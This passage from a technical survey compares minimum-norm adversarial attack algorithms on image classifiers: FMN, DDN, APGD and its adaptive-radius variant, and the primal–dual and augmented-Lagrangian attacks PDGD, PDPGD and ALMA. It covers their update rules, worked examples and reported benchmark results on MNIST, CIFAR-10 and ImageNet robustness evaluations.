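However, the margin at 0.5u is exactly zero, and FMN counts an image as misclassified only if its margin is negative. Since the attack still hasn't found a misclassified image, it applies the first rule again and gets ε = 0.5 + 0/2 = 0.5. The gradient direction hasn't changed, so the δ-step returns to 0.5u. In exact arithmetic, FMN repeats this until its steps run out and then returns nothing, although it reached the boundary in one step.

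An exact tie is unlikely in a network, because the gradient changes direction between steps and rounding errors usually leave the margin slightly above or below zero. But the attack can still approach the boundary from the correctly classified side without crossing it. For example, if the margin along a fixed direction is 1/(1 + s) − 0.5, where s is the distance moved, the boundary is at s = 1 and the successive estimates are 0.5, 0.875, 0.992 and 0.99997. Each estimate falls short because the margin flattens as s grows.

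DeepFool avoids this problem by lengthening its final perturbation by 2 per cent, and an FMN implementation could enlarge its early estimates in the same way. FMN could also start from an image that the classifier already misclassifies. It would then have an adversarial example from the beginning, so a zero margin would make ε grow by a factor of 1 + γ and push the perturbation over the boundary.

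### FMN on a curved boundary

On the curved boundary with margin 1 − a − ab, the gradient changes direction and the near-tie after the first step does no harm. The table shows the start of a 100-step run in which γ falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 and α from 1 to 0.00001. The nearest boundary point is at a distance of 0.818 and an angle of 27.7 degrees.

| Step | ε | Perturbation | Angle | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
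| 1 | 1.000 | (1.000, 0) | 0° | +0.0002 |
| 2 | 1.000 | (0.924, 0.382) | 22.5° | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.950 | (0.838, 0.448) | 28.1° | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.903 | (0.789, 0.439) | 29.1° | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.858 | (0.751, 0.415) | 28.9° | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.815 | (0.717, 0.388) | 28.4° | +0.005 |
| 7 | 0.856 | (0.757, 0.399) | 27.8° | −0.06 |

DDN visited almost the same points as FMN. Its second perturbation was (0.921, 0.383), and its later ones also differed from FMN's by only a few thousandths. FMN came within 0.2 per cent of the minimum at step 45 and DDN at step 39, so FMN's estimate of the first ε and its shrinking γ did not help here. The estimate helps more when the boundary is far from DDN's default starting norm of 1, as it is for the CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues attacked.

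The paths are so similar because each δ-step in the table pushes the perturbation to or past the edge of the ball. Shrinking it to norm ε then gives the same result as DDN's rescaling to norm ε. The two operations differ in L2 only if the perturbation is still inside the ball after the step, which can happen when α is small, when clipping has just shortened the perturbation, or when the gradient points back towards the original image.

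### Differences from DDN

Pintor and colleagues list five changes from DDN:

| | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of δ before clipping | exactly ε | at most ε |
| Loss | cross-entropy | logit margin |
| First ε | set by the user, usually 1 | estimated from the margin and its gradient |
| Change in ε per step | 5 per cent throughout | shrinks during the run |
| Starting image | the original | the original or an image that is already misclassified |

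The first change lets FMN use other norms. The L0 norm counts how many values a perturbation changes in the original image. Rescaling the perturbation leaves this count the same, so it can't bring the L0 norm to ε. FMN's projection instead keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

Rescaling a perturbation can change its L1 or L∞ norm, but it keeps the values in the same proportions. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, so with an L1 limit of 0.4, rescaling turns (0.6, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.1). Projection instead moves it to the nearest point within the limit, (0.4, 0). This removes the smaller value, so projection can make a perturbation sparse. With an L∞ limit of 0.2, rescaling turns (0.4, 0.1) into (0.2, 0.05), halving the second value even though it was already within the limit. Projection gives (0.2, 0.1), and over several steps it lets both values reach 0.2.

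Pintor and colleagues add that always forcing the perturbation to size ε makes it harder for the attack to explore nearby points and find a good direction, especially with sparse norms. Their L1 results fit this explanation. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median L1 norm was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the Brendel–Bethge attack and 4.79 for FAB. But DDN has no L1 version to compare with, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

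Changing the loss matters less in L2, because both attacks scale the gradient to a fixed length. The logit margin still avoids gradients that round to zero, and of the wrong classes, it considers only the one with the highest logit.

When FMN starts from a misclassified image, it first runs a ten-step binary search towards the original, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does. FMN also omits DDN's rounding to 256 levels, a difference not included in the five changes.

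### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other L2 attacks on 1,000 test images for each of seven models. Two models came from Mądry and colleagues and two from Rony and colleagues. The others were an ordinary MNIST network, an MNIST network trained for provable L∞ robustness, and a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images. Of the four other attacks, FAB came from the AdverTorch library and the rest from Foolbox.

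The table gives median L2 norms of untargeted perturbations. The first figure in each cell comes from per-image tuning, which kept the best of 10 to 16 runs on each image. The second comes from per-data-set tuning, which used one setting for all images.

| Model | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.45 / 1.54 | 1.49 / 1.63 | 1.43 / 1.75 | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.41 / 1.61 |
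| MNIST, Mądry | 1.36 / 1.59 | 4.22 / 5.15 | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.62 / 2.81 | 2.78 / 3.71 | 2.61 / 3.02 | 2.56 / 2.62 | 2.50 / 2.61 |
| MNIST, provable L∞ defence | 2.97 / 16.30 | not reported | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 0.72 / 1.11 | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
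| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.10 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

With per-image tuning, FMN had the lowest or joint lowest median on six of the seven models. Its lead over DDN was large only on the Mądry MNIST model, where its median was 1.23 against DDN's 1.71. Brendel and colleagues had reported a lower figure for their own attack on that model, 1.15, using more runs per image.

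Per-image tuning also gave FMN more computation than DDN. FMN ran for 1,000 steps with each combination of two values of γ₀, three of α₀ (the initial α) and two starting points, making 12 runs. DDN had five runs of 1,000 steps and five of 200, which is half as many steps in total. This difference may explain part of FMN's 2 to 5 per cent lead on most of the other models.

With one setting for each data set, FMN and DDN each had the smallest median perturbation on three of the seven models and tied on the other. Both did far better than the other attacks on most of the robust models. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, FAB, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge produced perturbations 15 to 28 per cent larger than FMN's. Some of that gap depends on how Pintor and colleagues tested the older attacks. They allowed Carlini–Wagner nine rounds of up to 250 steps but measured its result after 1,000 forward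 passes, enough for only four full rounds.

Most of the comparisons by Pintor and colleagues support their conclusion that FMN is less sensitive to its settings than the other attacks, but the comparison with DDN in L2 does not. When they switched from tuning per image to tuning per data set, the median perturbation norm rose by a smaller percentage for DDN than for FMN on five of the seven models. On the ordinary MNIST network, it rose by less than 1 per cent for DDN and by 14 per cent for FMN.

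One reason may be the wide range of α₀ values (1, 5 or 10). A step much longer than ε almost replaces the old direction with the current gradient. When ε is 0.6 and α₀ is 10, α stays above ε for 84 per cent of the run, compared with 44 per cent when α₀ is 1. A high α₀ therefore leaves fewer steps for the attack to refine its direction gradually.

FMN did worst relative to DDN on the provable L∞ defence. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image hinder FMN's first steps on such models. They propose averaging the gradients over several randomly perturbed copies of the image, which would require more computation per step.

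The targeted results are slightly better for FMN. With one setting for each data set, it had the lowest median norm on six of the seven models, though on four of those it beat DDN by only 0.01 to 0.03. Its lead was clear on the Mądry MNIST model, where its median was 2.13, against 2.59 for Brendel–Bethge and 2.72 for DDN. DDN again did best on the provable defence.

The choice of implementation can affect FMN's results more than the algorithmic differences between FMN and DDN do. On two models in the L2 tests by Cinà and colleagues, the original FMN code had optimality scores of 0.84 and 0.94, while Foolbox's version scored 0.58 and 0.62.

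### Cost and convergence

FMN's extra calculations add little time to each step on a large network. The table shows how much computation each attack needs on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model. Convergence means coming within 10 per cent of the attack's own result after 1,000 forward passes.

| Attack | Milliseconds per forward pass | Forward passes to converge |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 84.3 | 18 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 25.9 | 67 |
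| Brendel–Bethge | 26.6 | 22 |
| DDN | 24.1 | 13 |
| FMN | 24.9 | 28 |

On this model, FMN took 3 per cent longer per forward pass than DDN and needed about twice as many passes to converge. On the ordinary MNIST network, where each pass takes less time, it was 30 per cent slower per pass. Pintor and colleagues attribute the overhead to the update of ε, which may require calculating the norm of the gradient. In the untargeted L2 tests, their main claim that FMN is up to two to three times faster than other attacks holds only against FAB. In the targeted tests, Brendel–Bethge was also much slower than FMN, taking 48.7 milliseconds per forward pass on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model compared with 25.4 for FMN.

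The convergence figures are hard to compare across attacks because each attack is measured against its own final result. An attack that soon gets stuck at a large perturbation can appear to converge quickly. On the Mądry MNIST model, for example, Brendel–Bethge converged after 24 forward passes and FMN after 94. But Brendel–Bethge had to reach only about 1.47, 10 per cent above its final median of 1.34, while FMN had to reach about 1.35, almost Brendel–Bethge's final result. A fairer measure would count the passes each attack needs to reach the same distance.

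These counts also exclude the tuning runs and the backward passes. An attacker who runs FMN only once per image should expect distances closer to the per-data-set figures.

FMN converged fastest on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Rony and colleagues, after seven forward passes, and slowest on the provable MNIST defence, after 190. DDN needed four passes on the first model and 474 on the second. A number of passes that is enough for one model can therefore be too small for another, even if the images are the same size.

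### FMN against PGD on ImageNet

A minimum-norm attack can also compete with fixed-budget attacks at a single ε. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN and PGD for 1,000 forward passes each against two ordinary networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. For an L2 limit of 0.15, they counted an FMN run as a success if its smallest perturbation was within the limit.

| Network | PGD success (%) | FMN success (%) |
|---|---|---|
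| ResNet-18 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| VGG-16 | 61.4 | 66.2 |

FMN succeeded more often by 4 to 5 percentage points, although PGD spent all its steps at the tested ε.

However, the test may understate what a fixed-budget attack can do. PGD used one fixed step size, which Pintor and colleagues chose from six values using only 20 images. Those values included 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing between them, which is coarse for a ball of radius 0.15. A version of PGD that adjusts its step size would have been a stronger baseline.

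### Choosing the loss, optimiser and schedule automatically

FMN's δ-step combines a loss, an optimiser and a step-size schedule, and any of these can be replaced without changing how the attack updates ε. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) used this to build HO-FMN, which uses hyperparameter optimisation to select all three. This automatic search runs the attack with different settings and keeps the best combination. It also sets each component's numerical values, such as the initial step size.

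Floris and colleagues reported that the tuned attack was more effective than the original on several robust models. In a larger 2024 evaluation on 12 robust models, the tuned attack again found smaller perturbations. It replaces manual tuning with an automatic search, and any comparison with DDN or the original FMN should include the computation that search requires.

The search adds fewer steps per image when more images share its result. Trying 30 combinations on 100 images with 200 steps each takes 600,000 steps. If the attacker then evaluates 1,000 images, the search adds 600 steps per image, possibly more than the attack itself takes. For 10,000 images, it adds only 60. Pintor and colleagues instead ran 12 settings on every image for FMN, which requires 12 runs per image regardless of how many images are evaluated.

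### APGD: halving the step size when progress stops

FMN shrinks α on a schedule that depends only on the number of steps, so it shrinks α even if the perturbation is still improving quickly and can't shrink it sooner if α is too large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had developed a rule that responds to progress. Their fixed-budget attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), tries to raise a loss f within a ball of radius ε.

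Each step begins like PGD and then adds momentum, a fraction of the previous move:

z = P(xₖ + ηd),
xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

Here xₖ is the perturbed image after k steps, d is the gradient scaled to length 1 for L2, and η is the step size. P is the projection that keeps the image within the ball and the pixel limits. The step size starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball, so the first steps can reach any part of it.

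APGD checks its progress at fixed fractions of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, APGD keeps the step size η at 2ε if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the best loss improved. After halving η, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves η at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is ε/128.

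The gaps between checkpoints shrink during the run, so the attack takes large steps for a long initial phase and then reduces the step size more often. The gaps also depend on the total number of steps. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes after step 220, and the loss rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher. Ordinary PGD with momentum tended to level off at a worse loss with every fixed step size Croce and Hein tried.

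Croce and Hein compared APGD with the best of six PGD variants on each of 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. APGD reduced accuracy further on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the logit margin. With each loss, it lowered accuracy by an average of about 1 percentage point more than the single best PGD variant. On models trained for L2 robustness, APGD again gave the best result most often, and the choice of loss made little difference.

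They also introduced a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an untargeted attack it is

DLR = −L ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have logits of 6 and 2, the margin is 4 and DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, while the margin grows to 400. Logit scale matters less for APGD in L2, because the attack normalises the gradient. But DLR also changes the gradient's direction, because its denominator depends on the third-highest logit, so it gives an attacker a second way to search the same ball.

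In the linear example with ε = 0.6, APGD reaches 0.6u in its first step and stays there, because a fixed-budget attack is not designed to shrink a successful perturbation. Several more recent methods share this drawback. The L2 version of the attack in *SDM* (2026) takes a normalised gradient step and shrinks the perturbation only if it exceeds a preset budget. The attacks in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) also maximise cross-entropy within a fixed ball. Frank–Wolfe methods avoid projection by moving towards the point in the ball that maximises a linear estimate of the loss. This saves little computation in L2, where projection is already fast. To find the smallest perturbation with any of these attacks, an attacker must rerun it at different values of ε.

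### APGD-min: adding an adaptive radius

Scionis and colleagues removed the need for repeated runs in July 2026 with APGD-min, which combines APGD's steps with FMN's changing ε. Pintor and colleagues had already suggested that FMN might benefit from momentum and restarts, and APGD-min has both. For L2, it changes APGD in four ways:

1. It sets the first ε from the margin and gradient, using the same kind of linear estimate as FMN.
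2. After a success it shrinks ε towards the norm of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it enlarges ε. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.
3. It multiplies the step size by the same factor as ε.
4. When it halves the step size at a checkpoint, it returns to the best adversarial example instead of the image with the highest loss.

The third change scales the step size with ε, the radius of the ball. APGD starts with steps of length 2ε, so the step size is 4 when ε is 2. If ε falls to 0.5 and the step size stays at 4, each step is eight times as long as the radius and the attack almost discards its previous direction. Scaling reduces the step size to 1, which is again twice the radius. The checkpoints can then reduce it further.

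The fourth change follows from the different aim. The image with the highest loss may lie far beyond the boundary, where ε was larger, so returning to it could undo the attack's progress towards a smaller perturbation. The best adversarial example is the one with the smallest norm found so far.

An adaptive ε makes APGD's first checkpoint condition harder to interpret. With a fixed ball, a fall in the loss suggests that the last step overshot. When the ball shrinks, the maximum loss inside it usually falls, even if the perturbation's direction has improved. A rule that counts rises in the loss could therefore halve the step size too often. In the linear example with a margin loss, every reduction of ε along the correct direction lowers the loss.

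Scionis and colleagues ran APGD-min with both cross-entropy and DLR, for up to 500 steps or 1,000 passes per run. They report its L2 results only as part of attack ensembles, so it remains unknown whether it performs better than FMN or repeated runs of APGD. Their selection procedure included APGD-min in every L2 ensemble and left out both DDN and FMN.

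## Updating the penalty weight during the run

Carlini–Wagner keeps its penalty weight C fixed during each run and needs up to nine runs to find a good value. A penalty attack can avoid the repeated runs by raising the weight while the classifier still labels the image correctly and lowering it once the label is wrong. PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA do this at every step, much as DDN and FMN adjust the norm constraint ε.

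### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

A Lagrangian adds a problem's constraint to its objective, with a weight called a multiplier. For the minimum-norm problem with a squared norm, it is

‖δ‖₂² + λL(δ), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ has the same role as C, but the Lagrangian has no hinge, so the margin still counts after it turns negative. The attack changes δ to lower the Lagrangian and changes λ to raise it. The Lagrangian's slope in λ is the margin, so λ should rise while the margin is positive and fall while it is negative.

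In the linear example, δ = su and the margin is g(d − s). For a given λ, the best length is s = λg/2. Putting this back into the Lagrangian gives λgd − λ²g²/4, which is highest at

λ = 2d/g.

That is the threshold a fixed-penalty attack has to search for, and at that threshold the best length is exactly d. With d = 0.5 and g = 2, both λ and s should settle at 0.5.

Suppose each step changes s by −0.1 times the Lagrangian's slope in s and changes λ by 0.1 times the margin, starting from zero. These rates are only illustrative.

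| Step | λ | Length s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.464 | 0.160 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.682 | 0.454 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.691 | 0.538 | −0.08 |
| 17 | 0.607 | 0.619 | −0.24 |
| 22 | 0.501 | 0.574 | −0.15 |
| 27 | 0.456 | 0.506 | −0.01 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

At step 5 the penalty weight λ is nearly right, but the perturbation is still too small, so λ keeps rising until the image crosses the decision boundary. By then λ is 38 per cent too high, and the perturbation overshoots. The swings shrink, and by step 60 λ and the perturbation size are both within 0.004 of 0.5, so a single run finds both.

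However, the rates have to suit the model. If the margin is ten times as steep, λ should settle at 0.05, but with the same rates the swings grow instead of shrinking. In a network, the problem is also non-convex, so the two updates may never settle. All three attacks therefore return the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run.

### PDGD: gradient steps on the perturbation and the weight

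Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, introduced two attacks based on this idea. The simpler one is primal–dual gradient descent (PDGD). "Primal" refers to the perturbation and "dual" to the multiplier. PDGD splits the multiplier into two positive weights that add up to 1 and lowers

λ₁‖δ‖₂ + λ₂ log(1 + e^L).

The second term is a smooth version of the hinge. Its slope with respect to the margin is close to 1 when the classifier is confidently right, 0.5 at the boundary and close to zero far beyond it. For two classes, it equals the cross-entropy loss for the wrong class, so it avoids the flat region that slows untargeted cross-entropy.

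Each step works as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of this sum.
2. Update δ with the Adam optimiser and clip the image to the pixel limits.
3. Raise λ₂ relative to λ₁ if the classifier is right, or lower it if the classifier is wrong.
4. Save δ if it is the smallest successful perturbation so far.

The weights depend only on whether the classifier is right, so steeper logits don't make them change faster. Multiplicative updates keep the weights positive, and a moving average smooths them. As printed, the paper's formula for this step raises λ₂ when the image is misclassified and contains nothing that would lower it, so anyone implementing the attack should follow the paper's description instead.

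The weight updates use the label while the δ updates use a smooth loss, so the two optimise different functions. Matyasko and Chau acknowledge that this guarantees only an equilibrium weaker than a saddle point.

In the linear example, the right ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 1. At a ratio of 2, the best perturbation has length 1.05, about twice the necessary length. Below 0.68, the best perturbation is zero. Matyasko and Chau start the weight at 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1. If every failed step adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the ratio, the ratio takes about 20 steps to reach 0.68, and until then the best perturbation is still zero. Smoothing makes the ratio take even longer to reach 0.68.

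This matches PDGD's "slow start" in a comparison with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both attacks had the same total number of gradients, which PGD had to divide among five perturbation sizes. PDGD was slower at first but lowered accuracy further once the gradient budget was large enough. Starting with a higher weight sped it up.

### PDPGD: a proximal step for the norm

Primal–dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) takes a gradient step on the misclassification loss alone, then shrinks the result with a proximal operator. For a function f and a strength t, the proximal operator moves a point v to the u that minimises

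t f(u) + ½‖u − v‖₂².

The result balances a low value of f against staying close to v. When f is the L2 norm, the answer is

max(1 − t/‖v‖₂, 0) v.

This shortens v by t without changing its direction, or returns zero if v is shorter than t. For example, with t = 0.1, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.54, 0.72), and its norm falls from 1 to 0.9. In PDPGD, t is the step size multiplied by λ₁/λ₂, so the perturbation shrinks faster when the norm has more weight.

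In L2, the proximal operator adds little to ordinary gradient descent. The gradient of ‖δ‖₂ is a unit vector along δ, so a gradient step also shortens the perturbation by a fixed amount. The two steps differ mainly near zero, where the gradient step can overshoot and the proximal step stops at zero. The operator is more useful for the L1 and L∞ norms, which have sharp corners, and for L0, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. For non-smooth convex problems, the error of proximal descent falls as 1/T over T steps, compared with 1/√T for ordinary subgradient descent.

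Matyasko and Chau don't say which version produced their L2 results. Their list of the computation per step includes a proximal operator only for the other three norms, which suggests that they used PDGD for L2.

### Results for the primal–dual attacks

Matyasko and Chau ran 500 steps from each random starting point, then refined the best perturbation for another 500, so ten starts take 5,500 steps and 100 take 50,500. For each model, they used a single start to choose the learning rate for δ from three values, but kept the multiplier's settings fixed. They also tuned the initial ε and γ of DDN for each model and ran DDN once, for 10,000 steps on MNIST and 1,000 on the other data sets.

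The table gives mean L2 norms over 1,000 images per model, excluding those the model already misclassified. Every attack shown succeeded on all the remaining images. The numbers of starts are in brackets.

| Model | DDN | FAB | Primal–dual, fewer starts | Primal–dual, more starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 (100) | 0.98 (10) | 0.98 (100) |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 1.71 | 1.12 (100) | 1.11 (10) | 1.06 (100) |
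| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 2.29 | 2.25 (100) | 2.20 (10) | 2.18 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.211 | 0.206 (100) | 0.204 (10) | 0.202 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.751 | 0.715 (100) | 0.699 (10) | 0.695 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.738 | 0.698 (100) | 0.685 (10) | 0.682 (100) |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 0.40 | 0.41 (10) | 0.39 (1) | 0.38 (10) |
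| Restricted ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 2.28 | 2.35 (10) | 2.17 (1) | 2.10 (10) |
| Restricted ImageNet, trained against L2 attacks | 3.56 | 3.67 (10) | 3.56 (1) | 3.54 (10) |

The primal–dual attack had the lowest mean on every model, but its lead over DDN was large only on the L∞-trained MNIST model. On that model, its mean with ten starts was also slightly lower than FAB's with 100. Averaged over the three MNIST models, the ten starts took 122 seconds, compared with 2,974 for FAB.

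The time comparison with DDN depends on the data set. On MNIST, ten starts took half of DDN's 254 seconds, but only because DDN ran for 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, ten starts took 1,157 seconds against DDN's 165, but found perturbations 3 to 7 per cent smaller. On Restricted ImageNet, one start took 5,127 seconds and DDN took 3,703.

On CIFAR-10, the primal–dual attack with a single start gives a fairer comparison with DDN, since its 500 steps plus 500 for refinement match DDN's budget. Averaged over the three models and five perturbation sizes, accuracy was 36.5 per cent under the primal–dual attack and 37.8 per cent under DDN. Ten starts reduced the primal–dual figure to 36.1 per cent and 100 starts to 35.9 per cent, so most of the gain over DDN didn't depend on restarts. Matyasko and Chau didn't test FMN.

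Restarts can still help where the gradient is zero along a useful direction. For example, with the boundary 1 − a − b² = 0, DDN stays on the first axis, where b = 0. If b starts slightly above or below zero, the gradient moves it further from zero and towards the nearest boundary point. DDN would also leave the axis from such a start, so this advantage doesn't come from the multiplier.

### Why a standard augmented Lagrangian method is too slow

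ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, comes from Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. Rony was also the first author of the DDN paper. An augmented Lagrangian replaces the straight-line term λL(δ) with a curved penalty P. The slope of P at the boundary equals the multiplier, μ. The slope increases when the image is correctly classified and decreases when it is misclassified. A second number, the penalty parameter ρ, sets how sharply the penalty curves. (It has nothing to do with the robustness curve.)

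The standard method has two nested loops. The inner loop minimises the distance plus P until it has nearly converged. The outer loop then sets μ to the slope of P at the point the inner loop reached. If the constraint hasn't improved enough, the outer loop also multiplies ρ by a factor, typically between 2 and 100.

Rony and colleagues found that nested loops weren't competitive for attacks. An attack typically has a few hundred steps in total, and repeated inner loops use them up quickly. The inner loop also needs a convergence rule, which is hard to design and makes the total number of steps unpredictable. ALMA therefore merges the loops and updates μ and the perturbation at every step.

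### The ALMA algorithm

ALMA starts from the original image with μ = ρ = 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Run a forward pass and compute the constraint value c, which is the DLR loss from APGD with its sign reversed.
2. Find the slope of P at c and move μ part of the way towards it.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the distance plus P(c), update the image and clip it to the pixel limits.
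4. After every ten steps, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has not yet found an error and c has fallen by less than 5 per cent since the last check.

The constraint value c is negative only when the image is misclassified, and it never exceeds 1. Like DLR, it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, which removes one cause of the growing swings in the linear example. This also makes it easier to use the same starting values of μ and ρ for every model.

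The penalty function, called P₂, is

P₂(c) = μc + μρc² + ρ²c³/6 if c ≥ 0,
P₂(c) = μc/(1 − ρc) if c < 0.

The slope of P₂ is μ + 2μρc + ρ²c²/2 on the correctly classified side and μ/(1 − ρc)² on the misclassified side. When μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 3.5 at c = 1, 1 at the boundary and 0.44 at c = −0.5. Rony and colleagues chose P₂ because its slope rises quickly. An earlier comparison of penalty functions had ranked a quadratic penalty as more reliable, but the slope of that penalty at c = 1 is only 2. With the quadratic penalty, μ grew too slowly, so the attack kept raising ρ, which helps it find an error but makes the final perturbation larger.

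A steep penalty can also make μ spike. If c stays at 1 for three steps, setting μ directly to the slope raises it from 1 to 3.5, then 11, then 33.5. ALMA uses an exponential moving average, which keeps a fixed share of the old μ at each step. After three steps, μ reaches 1.91 if that share is 0.9 and 9.75 if it is 0.5. Rony and colleagues used 0.9 for runs of 1,000 steps and 0.5 for runs of 100, since heavy smoothing is too slow for a short run. On one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the final norm from 2.13 to 1.71. They call their changes to the standard method crucial, but they measured the effect of one change alone only on this image.

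ALMA sets the initial step size separately for each image. In L2, it uses the size at which a step along the gradient of c would produce a perturbation of norm 0.1. The step size stays constant until the attack finds its first adversarial example, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA's optimiser combines momentum with RMSProp, which scales each pixel's step by a running average of its squared gradient.

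### ALMA's L2 results

Rony and colleagues tested ALMA on all 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. They chose the share for the moving average according to the number of steps, used an initial distance of 0.1 for all models, and kept the other settings fixed. The table gives median L2 norms after 100 steps (200 passes) and 1,000 steps (2,000 passes) for all three attacks. Rony and colleagues give no run times.

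| Model | DDN | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.39 / 1.37 | 1.53 / 1.39 | 1.38 / 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.74 / 2.66 | 2.67 / 2.67 | 2.68 / 2.59 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks (TRADES) | 2.17 / 1.91 | 2.24 / 1.99 | 1.74 / 1.55 |
| MNIST, provable L∞ defence | 1.46 / 0.97 | 2.14 / 1.34 | 4.96 / 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
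| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Augustin) | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 attacks | 1.09 / 1.10 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.54 |

After 1,000 steps, ALMA had or tied for the lowest median on eight of the ten models. It was the only one of the three attacks to succeed on every image. After 100 steps, ALMA led on only four models, while FMN led on five.

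The difference is clearest on the provable MNIST defence. With 100 steps, ALMA's median perturbation norm was more than three times DDN's, although ALMA succeeded on more images (98.9 per cent against 94.3). With 1,000 steps, ALMA's median fell to about a quarter of its 100-step value but was still above DDN's. FMN failed on 32 per cent of the images with 100 steps and 11 per cent with 1,000, which raises its medians.

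Rony and colleagues also ran a targeted version of APGD inside a binary search over ε. Its medians were within 0.04 of ALMA's 1,000-step results on all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, but it used about five times as many passes. On the TRADES model, its median was 3.36, more than twice ALMA's.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner searched for C over nine rounds of up to 1,000 steps, while ALMA adjusted its penalty weight during one run of 100 steps. Both attacks had a geometric mean of 0.40 for the three models' medians, but ALMA took 200 passes and Carlini–Wagner almost 16,000. Changing the weight during the run can therefore replace the repeated searches, although ALMA's loss and optimiser also differ from Carlini–Wagner's and may explain part of the reduction in passes.

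### A multiplier compared with a norm constraint

A change in ε takes effect immediately, because DDN rescales the perturbation in the same step. A change in the multiplier only shifts the balance between the norm and the loss, and the optimiser may need many steps to reach the new balance. This lag causes the overshoot in the linear example. It may also explain why ALMA gains more than DDN from a longer run on most models.

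The multiplier also adds settings. DDN needs an initial ε, its rate of change and a schedule for the step length. ALMA needs starting values for μ and ρ, a smoothing factor for the moving average, three settings for raising ρ, limits on μ and an initial distance. ALMA's results suggest that most of these can stay the same across models, whereas Matyasko and Chau chose a learning rate for each model.

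In return, ALMA can minimise distances for which projection is difficult, because it needs only a gradient of the distance, whereas DDN and FMN must be able to bring a perturbation to a given size. Rony and colleagues used ALMA with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and agrees better with human judgement than some older measures. For each data set, they took the geometric mean of the median distances for three models. On ImageNet, this mean was 0.011 for ALMA with 1,000 steps and 0.021 for a Carlini–Wagner attack that was adapted to LPIPS and used more steps. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack did better, at 0.0047 against ALMA's 0.0060. ALMA's mean on CIFAR-10 was about four times as high after 100 steps as after 1,000, so its slow early progress is not limited to L2.

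A method designed for a particular norm can still do better. For L1 attacks on ImageNet, FMN's geometric mean was 7.6 after 1,000 steps and ALMA's was 12.1, though FMN failed on 6 per cent of the images and ALMA on none. PDPGD did well in L1 because its proximal operator suits that norm. On the L∞-trained MNIST model, its perturbations had a mean L1 norm of 2.32, compared with 3.48 for FAB.

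## Attacks compared at the same number of passes

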